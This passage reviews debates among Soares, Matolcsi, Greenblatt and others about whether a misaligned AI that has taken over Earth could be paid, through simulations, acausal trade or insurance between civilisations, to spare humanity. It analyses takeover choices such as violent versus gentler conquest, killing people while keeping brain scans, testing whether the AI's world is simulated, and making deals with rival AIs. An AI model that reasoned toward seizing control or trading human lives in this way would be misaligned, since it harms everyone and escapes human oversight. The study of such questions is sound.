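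Another reader strongly disagreed, and would take a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, loved ones included, over a 1% chance of anything at all and a 99% chance of extinction. Someone with those values would make this trade, because one planet matters far more where everyone is about to die than a few extra planets do in a future that is already going well. Soares's argument therefore works for people who want to maximize total happiness, but not for those who care about particular people or want some survivors in every branch.

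A critic also thought Soares had argued against too strong a claim. The post makes a good case that an AI would not give humans half the universe, but people hoping for mercy need far less. The critic thought misaligned AIs were "somewhat likely" to spend at least a small share of their resources, between a trillionth and a millionth, on what living humans want.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* asks for a share of that size. He imagines that humans build an aligned superintelligence, settle a large part of the universe, and use a little of it to simulate societies that are about to build a powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must:

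- stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, and otherwise leave the humans unharmed;
- rewrite itself so that it will never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out;
- do so before it makes itself much cleverer or starts testing whether its world is real.

An AI that passes the test by sparing humanity gets ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. One that fails can expect at most a server to run on. If an AI spares humanity and turns out to be in the real world, it loses the use of one planet and can still take everything else.

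A paperclip maximiser that spares the humans gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it is not, so it should spare them if the probability that it is in a simulation is above one in eleven.

Matolcsi would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving everybody alone. He would reduce that number for each person the AI killed while taking over, but would still give two if it left some people living in freedom. He would also give at most two for running copies of everyone's brain in a virtual world. He would add as many as ten more planets for improvements to Earth that he approved of and its inhabitants didn't mind.

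Soares had argued that humans could not tell an AI what they wanted. Someone who asked for diamonds would have to define them in terms that fit the AI's way of thinking, and "the good" is much harder to define than a diamond. Matolcsi answers that the AI only has to predict what would earn the reward, as it did throughout its training. He also asks only that it leave people alone, which is a much simpler request than creating the best possible future, though an AI could still misjudge what counts as freedom or which interventions the simulators would accept.

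The post's title is partly a joke. Matolcsi took the word "bamboozle" from Soares and says in a footnote that there is no trick. Humans in luckier worlds give up more than they get back in order to save humans in unluckier ones. He accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who wants to maximise total happiness, since ten planets could hold far more happy people than one. He would still make the deal, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

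### Why he calls it a trade

Soares uses "threat" to mean a commitment to harm somebody in order to change what they do, even though carrying it out would leave you worse off. He expects a sensible AI to ignore people who threaten it only because the threat might work. To influence such an AI, they would have to be willing to carry out the threat even if they were certain it would achieve nothing.

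Matolcsi agrees, mainly for moral reasons, that nobody should threaten the simulated AIs, and says he isn't doing so. For most goals an AI might have, the simulations leave it better off. A paperclip maximiser can refuse the offer and still have whatever it can take in the real world, or accept it for a chance of ten more planets. He wants every AI he creates, including those that fail, to end up glad that it exists.

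Soares was not persuaded that this covers every AI. Suppose an AI cares about the average experience of all its copies, and would otherwise have only one copy, in the real world, with a perfect score of 1. Creating a thousand more copies and giving them 0.5 each unless they cooperate would pull the average down to just over 0.5. That AI would be better off if nobody ran the simulations, so to it they are a threat. Matolcsi's defence works for an AI that wants more of something in the world, such as paperclips, which is the sort of AI he mostly has in mind.

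The simulators also have to offer the AI the particular thing it wants. Soares pointed out that they would struggle to work out what had killed everyone in other branches. If 1% of branches end in paperclips, another 1% in giant gold obelisks and so on, they would have to trade with many different AIs. Matolcsi replied that they could choose kinds of AI at random, in proportion to how often each really takes over.

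Suppose a hundred kinds of AI are equally common. Each receives a hundredth of the total compensation, but it also rules only a hundredth of the lost worlds, so it gives up a hundredth of the total resources needed to spare humanity. The ratio of what it receives to what it gives up is therefore the same as if there were only one kind. One commenter objected that there might be 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many for anyone to compensate. Matolcsi answered that no single civilisation has to cover them all, because survivors in different branches would sample different AIs. This works if the survivors can sample accurately, which he thinks they could do by simulating how such AIs come about.

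Some AIs may want things that no decent person would agree to provide. Matolcsi suggests bargaining with them too. If an AI's great joy were hunting foxes, he might offer it thirty planets instead of ten on condition that it hunted robot foxes with no feelings. He expects that no acceptable deal would exist with some AIs.

### A planet, or a year

An AI that can reach billions of galaxies would lose almost nothing by giving up one planet, but it may lose much more by delaying its expansion to spare humanity. The fastest way to start spreading through space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would make the planet uninhabitable. An AI that leaves people alive might have to start more slowly, and the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of its reach every year.

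Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the yearly loss at "about one part in five billion". Something leaving Earth today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach places now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which is three or four galaxies out of roughly 20 billion.

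The loss is greater if aliens are expanding towards us, because they will take some of what the AI leaves. Matolcsi argues that the nearest aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since they would otherwise have conquered Earth already. He concludes that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million by delaying a year.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that humans appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and that fast-spreading aliens would explain this by leaving no room for latecomers. They use a model of expanding civilisations to estimate that we could meet such aliens in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

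Suppose an AI and its neighbours all spread at nearly the speed of light and meet after 200 million years. Ignoring the expansion of space, the AI ends up with a region about 200 million light years in radius. If it starts a year late, its border moves in by half a light year on every side, so it loses 3 × 0.5 ÷ 200 million of its volume, or about one part in 130 million. If they meet after 2 billion years, it loses about one part in 1.3 billion. So Matolcsi's limit looks about right for a one-year delay.

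Hanson and colleagues expect each expanding civilisation to control at least about 100,000 galaxies. One part in a hundred million of that is a thousandth of a galaxy, or about a hundred million stars in a galaxy like ours, so ten planets would not come close to making up for the loss. Matolcsi accepts this and says that if a simulated AI cared about delay, he would find out how much it expected to lose and give it significantly more.

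He also doubts that the AI would lose a whole year. The AI would be wise to spend some time making sure it could control its probes before sending them to distant galaxies, and it could build its factories on Mars. A commenter was less optimistic, because every extra year also adds to the risk that somebody else builds a hostile AI or an asteroid hits.

### A gentler takeover costs much more

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with most of Matolcsi's argument but thought the payment was far too small. He put it at between a billionth and a ten-millionth of the payers' resources. He later added that such a payment would only influence what an AI did once it was almost completely in control. Changing how it took over, or delaying it while it was competing with other AIs, would cost much more.

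Suppose a violent takeover has a 90% chance of success and a gentler one has an 89% chance. By choosing the gentler one, the AI gives up about one percentage point of its chance at everything, which is a million times Matolcsi's limit for a year's delay. Matolcsi likewise concludes that the AI would have no reason to drop nuclear weapons on Papua New Guinea for the sake of it, but that his ten planets would not stop it from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to winning.

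Greenblatt also mentioned that the AI might be impatient. All the figures above assume that a paperclip made in a billion years is worth as much to the AI as one made today. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a single year's delay would lose it about 1% of all it hoped to gain. A bargain that offered only enough to compensate a patient AI would then not be worth accepting.

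### How much the payers would have to give

The payers' share depends on how common they are. Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI loses by sparing humans. Let *r* be the total weight of the worlds where somebody is willing to pay, compared with the worlds where such an AI has taken over. (A world's weight is how much it counts in the AI's expected-value sum.) If the payers spend a share *g* of their resources on the AI's goals, it gains *r* × *g* and loses *c*. It should spare the humans if

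*g* > *c*/*r*.

This assumes that every world has the same resources, that the AI values each extra unit of resources equally, and that those making the offer predict the AI's choice perfectly and give it resources only if it spares humans. If sparing humans raised the AI's chance of receiving the resources by only 50 percentage points, they would have to offer twice as much.

The table uses one in a hundred million for *c* and ten million galaxies for each side, a number within the range that Hanson and colleagues expect.

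| Payers' weight (*r*) | Share they must exceed (*c*/*r*) | In galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a hundred million | a tenth of one |
| 1/1,000 | one in 100,000 | 100 |
| one in a hundred million | everything | all ten million |

If civilizations that keep control of their AI are as common as AIs that have taken over, they can save humanity by giving up about one hundred-millionth of their resources. Matolcsi imagines dividing a successful future equally among everyone alive today. Eighty people could then provide enough by pooling their shares, since they are about one hundred-millionth of the world's population. He adds that it would take more people in practice, since success may be less likely than failure and the AI should clearly gain from the trade.

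If payers are a thousand times rarer, they need the whole shares of about 80,000 people, which still seems possible. In the last row, the payers could hand over everything they own and the AI would only break even, so it would have no reason to accept.

The same calculation shows why Greenblatt's warning matters. If a gentler takeover reduces what the AI expects to gain by 1%, trading partners as common as such AIs must give more than 1% of everything they have to make up for it. If they are a hundred times rarer, they would have to give more than they have.

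In the discussion, Soares accepted this calculation and agreed that the AI would gain from the survivors' offer if the share they offered, multiplied by their share of reality, exceeded what the AI would lose. He doubted that survivors would be common enough to meet that condition, and this became the main dispute in the debate about insurance.

### Other bidders

The AI might also get better offers from other AIs. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turned one of its own planets into staples. If that branch also has more weight than the branches where humans survived, that AI's offer could easily beat the humans'.

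Matolcsi doubts that many other bidders would want Earth in particular. He would give up a galaxy in a world where humans win to save Earth in a world where they lose. An AI that only maximizes staples would never give up that much for one planet. It might make other deals, such as asking for objects that work as both staples and paperclips, but these need not affect the bargain over Earth.

He seems mostly right. The staple maker doesn't care which planet its staples come from, and the AI has a vast number to choose from. But the staple maker's offer still raises the price. If the AI can get two planets' worth of paperclips for every planet it sells, each planet it gives up for humans costs it twice as much, and so does each galaxy it loses through delay. The payers would have to give more than 2*c*/*r*. This would double each share in the table, which matters little in the first two rows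 but rules out any payers already near their limit.

Rivals are more dangerous when they bid for the same thing. A commenter on Soares's post describes humans who will release a paperclip maximiser only if it gives them half the universe. The AI instead makes a deal with a staple maximiser that another laboratory will release in a few months. The humans refuse to release the first AI, and the second takes over and turns three quarters of the universe into paperclips and one quarter into staples. The humans get nothing, and both AIs do better than they would have under the humans' deal. However small a share the humans ask for, the first AI could in principle do better by dealing with the second.

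That case concerns an AI that is still confined. An AI that has taken over can ignore laboratories that no longer exist, but some bidders might still want something particular from Earth. One commenter wondered about worlds where humans never evolved and another animal's descendants built a friendly AI. If ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of building one, they could have far more to spend than we do. Matolcsi doubted that the descendants of crows would care much about ordinary crows. But humans who had lived through the arrival of powerful AI would remember fearing that it would kill their families.

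### Does it matter how many simulations they run?

Matolcsi's original argument relies on there being more simulated AIs than real ones. Soares thought the number made no difference. If humans survive in only a billionth of reality and simulate the AI a trillion times there, an AI that counts copies would conclude that it was a thousand times more likely to be simulated than real. But all the survivors together still can't give it more than a billionth of reality. The one-in-eleven rule would therefore mislead an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips.

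Soares at first objected that Matolcsi wanted the AI to give up the whole universe. He withdrew that objection when Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for one planet, but he kept his objection about counting simulations. Matolcsi agreed that for an AI of this kind, a million simulations that each yield ten planets are worth exactly as much as one that yields ten million. In that case, the simulations serve only to predict what the AI will do, and any other accurate method would work as well.

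He would run the simulations anyway, because the first AI to take over might not reason like this. The thought that they were probably in a simulation would impress many people more than an argument about acausal trade. Spreading the same reward over many simulations takes few extra resources and might persuade an AI that thinks as those people do.

An AI that could be influenced by the number of simulations humans run would also be open to influence from everyone else who runs them. One commenter pointed out that the AI that conquers Earth could run simulations too, rewarding copies that ignored the humans. It would have far more resources than humans in the rare cases where they won, so it could always run more. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources, and that most would go to rewarding the AIs inside them. To win this contest, an AI would have to offer larger rewards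 than people who value Earth much more than it does.

Greenblatt expected such AIs to lose everything they had to whoever exploited them best. This undermines a more ambitious part of Matolcsi's scheme, which dealt with AIs that only want to survive. He had suggested guaranteeing such an AI's survival if it handed power to an AI aligned with humans. An AI that merely left people alone would have a 50% chance of surviving, and one that harmed them would have at most a 25% chance. But anyone who can run simulations can make a similar offer, so humans have no special claim to what the AI gives up. Matolcsi came to agree that this part of the scheme would probably fail.

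### Buying minds from the AI

Soares thinks that if anyone pays for humans, it will more likely be nearby aliens. Before killing everyone, the AI could scan their brains and store the scans in case it met someone who wanted them. If friendly aliens later reached the edge of its territory, they could buy the scans with paperclips and give the people somewhere to live. Because the two parties could meet, this would be an ordinary sale that needs no unusual decision theory. The aliens would also know exactly what to pay, rather than spreading their resources over everything a distant AI might want.

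By the end of the 2024 discussion, Soares thought that Matolcsi's scheme amounted to much the same thing as aliens openly trading with an AI for its creators. Suppose aliens hide from a young AI, watch whether it gives its creators one star, and give it two stars if it does. They could instead introduce themselves, give the AI one star in exchange for its creators, and give the creators the other star. Either way, the AI and its creators each end up with one star.

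Storing a copy of a mind takes extremely few resources. Greenblatt estimated that running the copies again one day would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe, and the AI could sell the same copy to several buyers. Nearly all the burden of sparing humans comes from keeping their bodies alive while the AI is getting started.

At Matolcsi's prices, an AI would do better to kill everyone and keep the copies. He offers ten planets for living people and up to two for copies, so keeping people alive earns the AI only eight to ten more, while a year's delay could lose it many millions of stars. To protect living people, the payers would have to make the difference between the two prices, multiplied by *r*, larger than what the AI loses by waiting. A commenter on Soares's post suggested they might do so if they believed that a copy was not really the same person, because they would then value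 physical survival and not just a record.

The buyers might not be kind. Soares expects some aliens to want human minds for their own purposes, and tells people to expect oblivion or, failing that, something very strange. He still describes this outcome as the AI killing everyone. He compares having to mention the possible sale every time to having to add, whenever you tell people to wear a seatbelt, that perhaps nobody can really die.

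Such a sale would also give the AI a reason that depends on what it finds. If Hanson and colleagues are right about the distances, the AI might have to store the scans for hundreds of millions of years before it met anyone, though this would take very few resources. But if it met all its neighbours and none wanted humans, it would no longer have a reason of this kind to keep even the copies. Matolcsi therefore wants humans to run their own simulations too, so that an AI that finds no friendly aliens within reach could still expect a reward from someone.

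## Insurance agreed in ignorance: the debate of 2024

Survivors elsewhere can save humanity only if there are enough of them to make the AI a worthwhile offer. Soares argued that someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of keeping control of its AI should not assume that humans keep control in a fifth of all branches. Much of the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* was about whether he was right, and whether a kind of insurance between civilisations could get round the problem.

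### Odds of success and shares of branches

Soares describes someone who thinks humanity's chances are 50/50 because two views of computer science seem equally likely. On one view, aligning a powerful AI is easy enough for a civilisation like ours to muddle through, so humans succeed in nearly every branch that starts from today. On the other, we are nowhere near capable of it, so humans fail in nearly every branch. The 50% describes the person's ignorance, much of which is logical uncertainty, rather than the weight of the surviving branches, which is a fact about the world and may be very close to 0 or 1.

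Humans mainly need rescuing if the second view is right, but then there may be hardly any survivors to offer the AI anything in return. Suppose a doomed civilisation could have succeeded only if 75 fair quantum coin tosses had all gone its way. The survivors would have 1/2⁷⁵ of the weight, or about one part in 4 × 10²², and an AI can reach very roughly 4 × 10²² stars. If the survivors gave the AI everything they had, it would gain about one star on average. Soares later stressed that 75 tosses is the point where the gain falls to about one star, not his estimate of how doomed we are.

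The limit is much lower if sparing humans delays the AI by a year. At Matolcsi's upper figure for the loss, one part in a hundred million, survivors 27 tosses away would already have too little to compensate the AI.

The number of tosses depends on how far back the surviving branches split from ours. An earlier split gives us more possible rescuers, but they care about us less. At one extreme are people who can already hear the AI's self-replicating factories approaching. Almost no version of them survives. At the other extreme are all species that ever evolve intelligence. Many of those may survive, but they have a vast number of doomed species to save and no particular attachment to ours.

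Matolcsi saw no reason to start counting from today rather than from 200 years ago. He thought the survivors only had to be similar enough to us for his writing the proposal to be evidence that they would carry out something like it. Even over five years, he found 75 tosses hard to believe, because so much could change. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip production, or El Salvador might legalise experiments to produce cleverer babies. Soares replied that he wouldn't be very surprised if we were more than "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm" away from a different outcome.

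Matolcsi then asked why, in that case, Soares worked on AI safety. Quantum events affected which child Soares's parents had, so if fifty years of such events could change the chance of success by only 2⁻⁷⁵, his whole career could not change it by more. He would then do more good by buying malaria bed nets.

Greenblatt put numbers on this by supposing that AI takeover would be one in ten billion more likely if Soares had never been born. One quantum coin toss about 35 years ago might have decided whether somebody equally useful was born, and so shifted the odds of takeover by one in ten billion. For branches that split only ten years ago, ten tosses might save Soares from an illness and give him an extra week of work. In a twenty-year career, that week would lower the odds by about one in ten trillion. Both shifts are far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵, which is about one in forty billion trillion.

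Soares answered that a fixed outcome is no reason to give up when you don't know what it is, and that his choices matter in the worlds where they could change the result. He conceded that 75 tosses would very likely be enough if they had started fifty years ago, because different people would have been born. If they started today and Earth really was doomed, his best guess was still that it would take more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it in detail.

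Greenblatt's calculation suggests that 2⁻⁷⁵ is too pessimistic as an average. It is weaker evidence about worlds where alignment is very hard, because Soares's work may help mostly in the easier ones. Greenblatt acknowledged that this part of the argument was messy. The calculation also doesn't show that survivors would have enough resources to secure a rescue. If they had only one ten-billionth of the weight, they would need a hundred times their total resources to make up for a year's delay. Greenblatt and Matolcsi both accepted that trade would be difficult at such odds.

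An infinite universe would not remove the problem. Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, argued that such a universe contains infinitely many surviving humans and infinitely many misaligned AIs, so the two sides should have equal bargaining power. A commenter replied that two infinite sets of worlds can still have unequal weight. Similarly, there are infinitely many multiples of a million, but they make up only one in a million whole numbers.

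### Paying for civilisations that never existed

Soares had another reason to doubt that distant survivors could reward an AI for sparing humanity. These survivors can easily imagine civilisations that might have built a misaligned AI, but it is much harder to identify the ones that did. He compared this to a gas that starts out compressed in one corner of a chamber and spreads to fill it. It is easy to describe an arrangement of particles that looks right for the gas now, but if you ran the laws of physics backwards from that arrangement, the particles would almost certainly not return to the corner.

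Survivors who guessed in this way would spend most of their resources on imaginary AIs. Each remaining bit of uncertainty would halve what the real AIs received. If one related branch in a billion survived, that would amount to about 30 halvings. Another 50 bits of uncertainty would bring the total to 80, too many for the survivors to trade for even a single star. Soares thought that even very advanced minds might be left with a thousand bits.

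Matolcsi replied that a simulated AI need not match any real one. He imagined a universe with just two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. They have different histories, and one of them lives in a simulation, but neither can tell which. God tells them both that the simulated AI will get ten real planets if it gives up one simulated planet, while the real AI will lose any planet it gives up. Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet, even though the simulators had never modelled the real AI.

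He also gave an example in which evolved species align their AI in half of many branches, and each successful species simulates two takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that has just taken over should put the chance that it is in a simulation at two thirds. Details such as its maker's name or the strength of gravity should not change this estimate if the AI can't tell whether they are more likely in a real world or a simulated one.

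The argument kept repeating itself until Matolcsi offered to bet $100 and let judges decide. While he and Soares were privately working out the terms, Soares changed his mind and called his own argument "straightforwardly incorrect". He accepted that if misaligned AIs cannot tell which case they are in, they will on average end up with more by taking the survivors' offer. He also accepted that survivors could use real civilisations as their sample, by waiting until aliens in their own region were about to launch a misaligned AI.

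Another commenter objected that an ideal reasoner might work out that nobody anywhere was simulating its particular world. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool, and that simulators could then get much less from the trade unless they used real aliens. Matolcsi's reply therefore works best for a young AI that can't yet tell whether its world is simulated. The AI could lose that doubt as it gets better at such calculations.

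### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt's version of the bargain resembles insurance. Before civilisations know whether they will keep control of their AIs, they agree that those that do will give resources to save those that don't. His example has three planets, each with an even chance of losing control to its AI. The inhabitants of each planet would give as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. A planet gets no help if it would have refused to contribute after keeping control. If the outcomes are independent, all three planets lose control one time in eight, so joining the pool raises each planet's chance of survival from 50% to 87.5%.

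Greenblatt assumed independence for simplicity, but the result depends heavily on it. Suppose 100 civilisations each have a 20% chance of success, and alignment is either easy, with probability 20%, or hard, with probability 80%. Which one it is is a mathematical fact, the same for everyone.

| How the outcomes are related | Winners if alignment is easy | Winners if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
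| **Independent of the fact** | about 20 | about 20 |
| **Completely decided by it** | 100 | 0 |
| **Partly decided by it** | about 90 | 2 or 3 |

In the first row, each winner has to save about four losers, and the chance that nobody wins is about one in five billion, so insurance makes almost everybody safe. In the second row, insurance achieves nothing, because either nobody needs help or nobody can give it. Each civilisation has the same 20% chance of survival as it had without the pool.

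The third row is probably more realistic. Each civilisation has a 90% chance of success if alignment is easy and a 2.5% chance if it is hard, which still averages 20%. If it is hard, each winner has about 39 losers to save. Spending one part in a hundred million of its resources on each would take about four ten-millionths of the total. So the pool still works despite a strong correlation, as long as a few civilisations succeed even when alignment is hard.

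Greenblatt and Soares disagreed about how few civilisations would keep control of their AI. Greenblatt asked Soares to imagine all the civilisations that Soares would judge about as competent as ours. Even in the worst tenth of the worlds where our own AI takes over, Greenblatt expected more than 0.1% of these civilisations to keep control, and his own guess was nearer 30%. Soares thought the failures might be "hypercorrelated". Much of his pessimism came from the possibility that alignment is manageable for a far better-organised civilisation but well beyond ours. In that case, most civilisations in a pool of ones like ours would fail, and the pool would be little better than one made up of all the branches of human history since about 12,000 years ago.

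At 0.1%, each winner would have to save 999 losers, which would take about a hundred-thousandth of its resources. The bargain could in principle work with 100,000 times fewer winners, so Greenblatt could be badly wrong about the share and still be right about the pool. But nobody has any evidence about how often other civilisations succeed, and Soares worries that the real share is smaller by a huge factor.

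One commenter described acausal trade as a "potential multiplier on our success". It can spread the benefits of success to civilisations that fail, but there is almost nothing to spread if the chance of success is close to zero everywhere.

### Real partners and impossible ones

If the winners really exist, in distant galaxies or other branches, an AI that has taken over has a reason to spare humans, because someone will make real paperclips in return. The AI doesn't have to be unsure about any mathematics. The bargain would still be worthwhile if it knew exactly how hard alignment is and that 2.5% of civilisations manage it. When the civilisations joined the pool, they needed to be unsure whether they would be among the winners or the losers, which is uncertainty about their own place among civilisations that really exist. Shared uncertainty about mathematics only makes the pool weaker,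 because it makes everyone likely to fail together.

If alignment is too hard for anyone, then no civilization in any galaxy or branch solves it, because mathematics is the same everywhere. Nobody will make paperclips for the AI in return for sparing humanity. The AI then has a reason to keep the bargain only if it still gives weight to worlds it knows are impossible, as in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin toss.

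Some commenters were happy to rely on such worlds. One thought the argument should work without any multiverse, as long as the AI follows something like UDT with a reasonable prior. Matolcsi deferred to this view and accepted that the partners did not need to "actually exist". Another commenter wrote a long defence of trading with agents who turn out not to exist. On this account, a friendly AI's weight in the trade depends on how likely humans were to build it, according to a prior that leaves the question open. If that probability was 15%, the friendly AI can trade as though it had 15% of the weight, even if no branch contains it.

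The same commenter pointed out that people buy insurance because they want things to actually go well, so a promise from someone who turns out not to exist is little use to them, however good it looked beforehand. A paperclip maximiser may mind less, since it cares only about the expected number of paperclips.

The humans who solved alignment would have a similar difficulty. Matolcsi wants to make paperclips to save his friends and their children, but if he knew that alignment had been easy all along, he would have to care about deaths in an impossible world. So both sides would have to follow something like UDT about mathematics, which neither would need to do in a trade between real partners.

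An AI that has not yet done the calculation falls between the two cases. It thinks the winners may be real, so its logical uncertainty can give it a reason to spare humans even if it cares only about the real world. But its takeover is already evidence that alignment is hard. If the mathematical fact decides every outcome, as in the second row of the table, the takeover proves that alignment is hard and that nobody will reward the AI for sparing humans. In the third row, the takeover lowers the probability that alignment is easy from 20% to 2.5%. Calculation could then remove the remaining doubt, and the AI would still have a reason to spare humans, but only because two or three civilisations in a hundred win even when alignment is hard.

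Differences in competence give the best reply to the worry about correlation. Suppose 10 of the 100 civilisations are careful and 90 are careless, and that there are three possibilities:

- With probability 10%, alignment is easy and all of them succeed.
- With probability 40%, it is harder and only the careful ones succeed.
- With probability 50%, it is too hard for any of them.

A civilisation that doesn't know whether it is careful or careless has a 14% chance of succeeding alone. Insurance raises its chance of survival to 50%, because in the middle case each careful civilisation can insure nine careless ones. This more than triples everyone's chances, even though all the outcomes depend on one mathematical fact.

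This helps because it makes real winners more likely, so it does not support the claim that logical uncertainty gives the AI a lasting reason. An AI that learned alignment was moderately difficult would have a better reason to spare humans than before, since it would know that the careful civilisations exist and can reward it. If it learned that alignment was too hard for anyone, it would lose that reason, unless it refused to act on what it had learned. For an AI that cares only about the real world, then, logical uncertainty can supply a temporary reason to spare humans, but a lasting one has to come from partners who exist.

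### Would the winners still want to pay?

Real partners could also lose their reason to join the pool. In the example above, a careful civilisation that knows it is careful gains nothing from joining. If alignment is easy or of middling difficulty, it succeeds anyway, and if alignment is too hard, there is nobody to save it. Matolcsi admits that once civilisations know how competent they are, "the most competent ones are no longer incentivized to enter into insurance contracts". He hopes that they will in some sense have joined before they knew.

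He had the same problem with another form of insurance, in which civilisations in large universes rescue those in smaller ones and hope that someone in a still larger universe will do the same for them. The civilisation in the largest universe would eventually learn that nobody in a larger one could rescue it, and after that it could rescue others only out of charity.

Soares compared us to a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit who asks healthy people to join him in insuring against cancer. They might give him money, but it would be charity. The smoker could say that they would have wanted to join before anybody had checked for tumours, but they could reply that they had never smoked, so their risk was lower even then.

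Greenblatt answered that the smoker should have joined at the age of ten. Refusing to pay after seeing who has the tumour would be like refusing in counterfactual mugging because you have looked up the digit of pi. He imagined a society of selfish people in which each child has a one-in-ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. If they all promised a millionth of any such fortune, the rest could have excellent health insurance. People do something like this when they buy life insurance while they are young and healthy. (He suspected that they don't insure their whole future income because of irrationality, legal obstacles and the tendency of bad risks to sign up first.)

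Soares thought the offer would hold only if the agent did not look into the fact it was asked to ignore. An agent offered something in return for not using a fact should compare what it is offered with what the fact is worth to it. A distant digit of pi may be worth very little, but knowing whether it reasons competently is worth a great deal, because it uses that reasoning to judge every offer, including this one. Competent civilisations would also have better insurance. If they feared that a small group of their own rebels would launch an AI too early, for example, they could work out what that AI would want and make a deal with it, rather than insure strangers who are probably doomed.

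Greenblatt denied that anyone had to trick a more competent civilisation into joining. He took Soares to put the risk of takeover at roughly 80 to 90%, which would still leave a civilisation that looked like ours a real chance of being one of those that provide the compensation. The commenter who had defended trade with nonexistent agents added that a winner's friendly AI would provide it, and that its makers' competence has little to do with how well it thinks. The AI could take account of everything physical about their history and ignore only the mathematical facts that determine whether people with that history succeed. This makes the makers' competence seem more like a digit of pi, although those facts, unlike a digit of pi, are connected to much else that a friendly AI knows.

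### Whether a promise can bind anyone

Matolcsi wanted to promise now to give up a tiny share of the universe later, to stop himself from changing his mind. He was afraid that AI would kill everyone he loved, so giving up that share to prevent it seemed clearly worthwhile. But he might feel differently if humanity succeeded and he and his friends had been safe for a million years. He worried that his future self would "decide that he is a total utilitarian after all", someone who cares only about the total amount of happiness, and would prefer to use the planets for that.

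Dai didn't see how it could, because nothing people can do today would bind them after such a transformation, and a later self who thought the trade a bad idea would have no reason to honor it. Dai compared this to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore.

Matolcsi agreed that the promise was not strictly binding, but thought the comparison helped his case. He thought the adult would usually keep a solemn childhood promise to give only a hundred-millionth of the fortune, which for a millionaire is one cent. Dai replied that the cent is trivial because people today soon run out of good uses for extra money. Dai argued that future utilitarians who can turn every planet into something they value will not run out in the same way, so a hundred-millionth of the universe will matter much more to them. Dai also doubted that they would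 feel they owed their former selves anything.

DiGiovanni asked why Dai expected a later self to honour UDT, when following it would also mean giving things up after the facts were known. Dai answered that no promise would be involved, and that a future Dai would follow something like UDT only if it still seemed right at the time. That position is consistent, but it means that whether the people who need rescuing are rescued depends on the philosophy the winners turn out to hold.

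Another commenter warned that acausal trade could be "really scary" and advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the scheme. Matolcsi saw a danger of blackmail and settled on a compromise. He said that if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know, argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it, unless a serious objection that nobody knows of today comes up. He added that if he were starting again, he would put more emphasis on the idea of an insurance contract between young civilisations.

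An AI doesn't have to be certain that the winners will keep their side of the deal, because a larger offer can make up for some doubt. But the doubt could be very large, since an AI able to predict future humans might conclude that nearly all of them will turn into the kind of utilitarian Matolcsi fears becoming.

Matolcsi also thought that making the promise would help because it is evidence that people in luckier branches are making it too, so we would be partly responsible for saving ourselves. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry someone out of a burning building and takes some of the credit, because the child would have done the same if big and strong enough. Matolcsi replied that the comparison fails if the survivors are the same people in another branch, since their decisions would then be closely linked to ours. This is fair, but Soares expects those branches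 to have the least weight. Civilisations that split from ours long ago may be more plentiful, but our promises tell us less about what they will do.

### Paying out of kindness

Winners might also help without any contract. Soares pointed out that people who say they would rescue aliens killed by a misaligned AI don't usually add that the aliens must have been willing to do the same for us. This sounds more like kindness than trade. He expected the whims of aliens to matter more than their contracts, though he came to accept that the share acting out of obligation was "not vanishingly small".

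Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to save humanity. He guessed that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering given his own view of the risk from AI, and 20% given Soares's, provided kind civilisations had not already bought most of what was worth buying. The commenter who defended trade with nonexistent agents gave insurance about a 30% chance of saving humanity to a substantial extent if its AI was misaligned and nothing that took fewer resources had saved it. None of these figures comes from a model, so they show little more than that people who had thought about insurance at length took it seriously.

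At one point Greenblatt supposed, conservatively, that evolved species control 1% of everything and spend a millionth of that on saving others. That is a hundred-millionth of everything, which is also the most that Matolcsi thought the AI would lose from a year's delay. On those numbers, kindness could only just make up for that loss. Soares doubted even the millionth, because he expected species to concentrate on saving those most like themselves. He also wondered whether inhuman aliens would trade for what humans want. They might, for example, give each person freedom and a supply of wishes, and many people might not survive that.

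Kindness has one clear advantage over insurance, because a civilisation that finds out it was always going to succeed may still want to save those that were not. But kindness alone does not ensure that the AI gets its paperclips. By the time a kind civilisation decides whether to make them, it has already predicted what the AI did, and the humans are either safe or dead. More paperclips will not help them, so a civilisation that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would keep its resources. One that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would have little more reason to make the paperclips, because it already knows the AI's choice. For the trade to work, the civilisation has to be the sort of agent that keeps its side of a bargain after the other side has acted, and the AI has to expect this.

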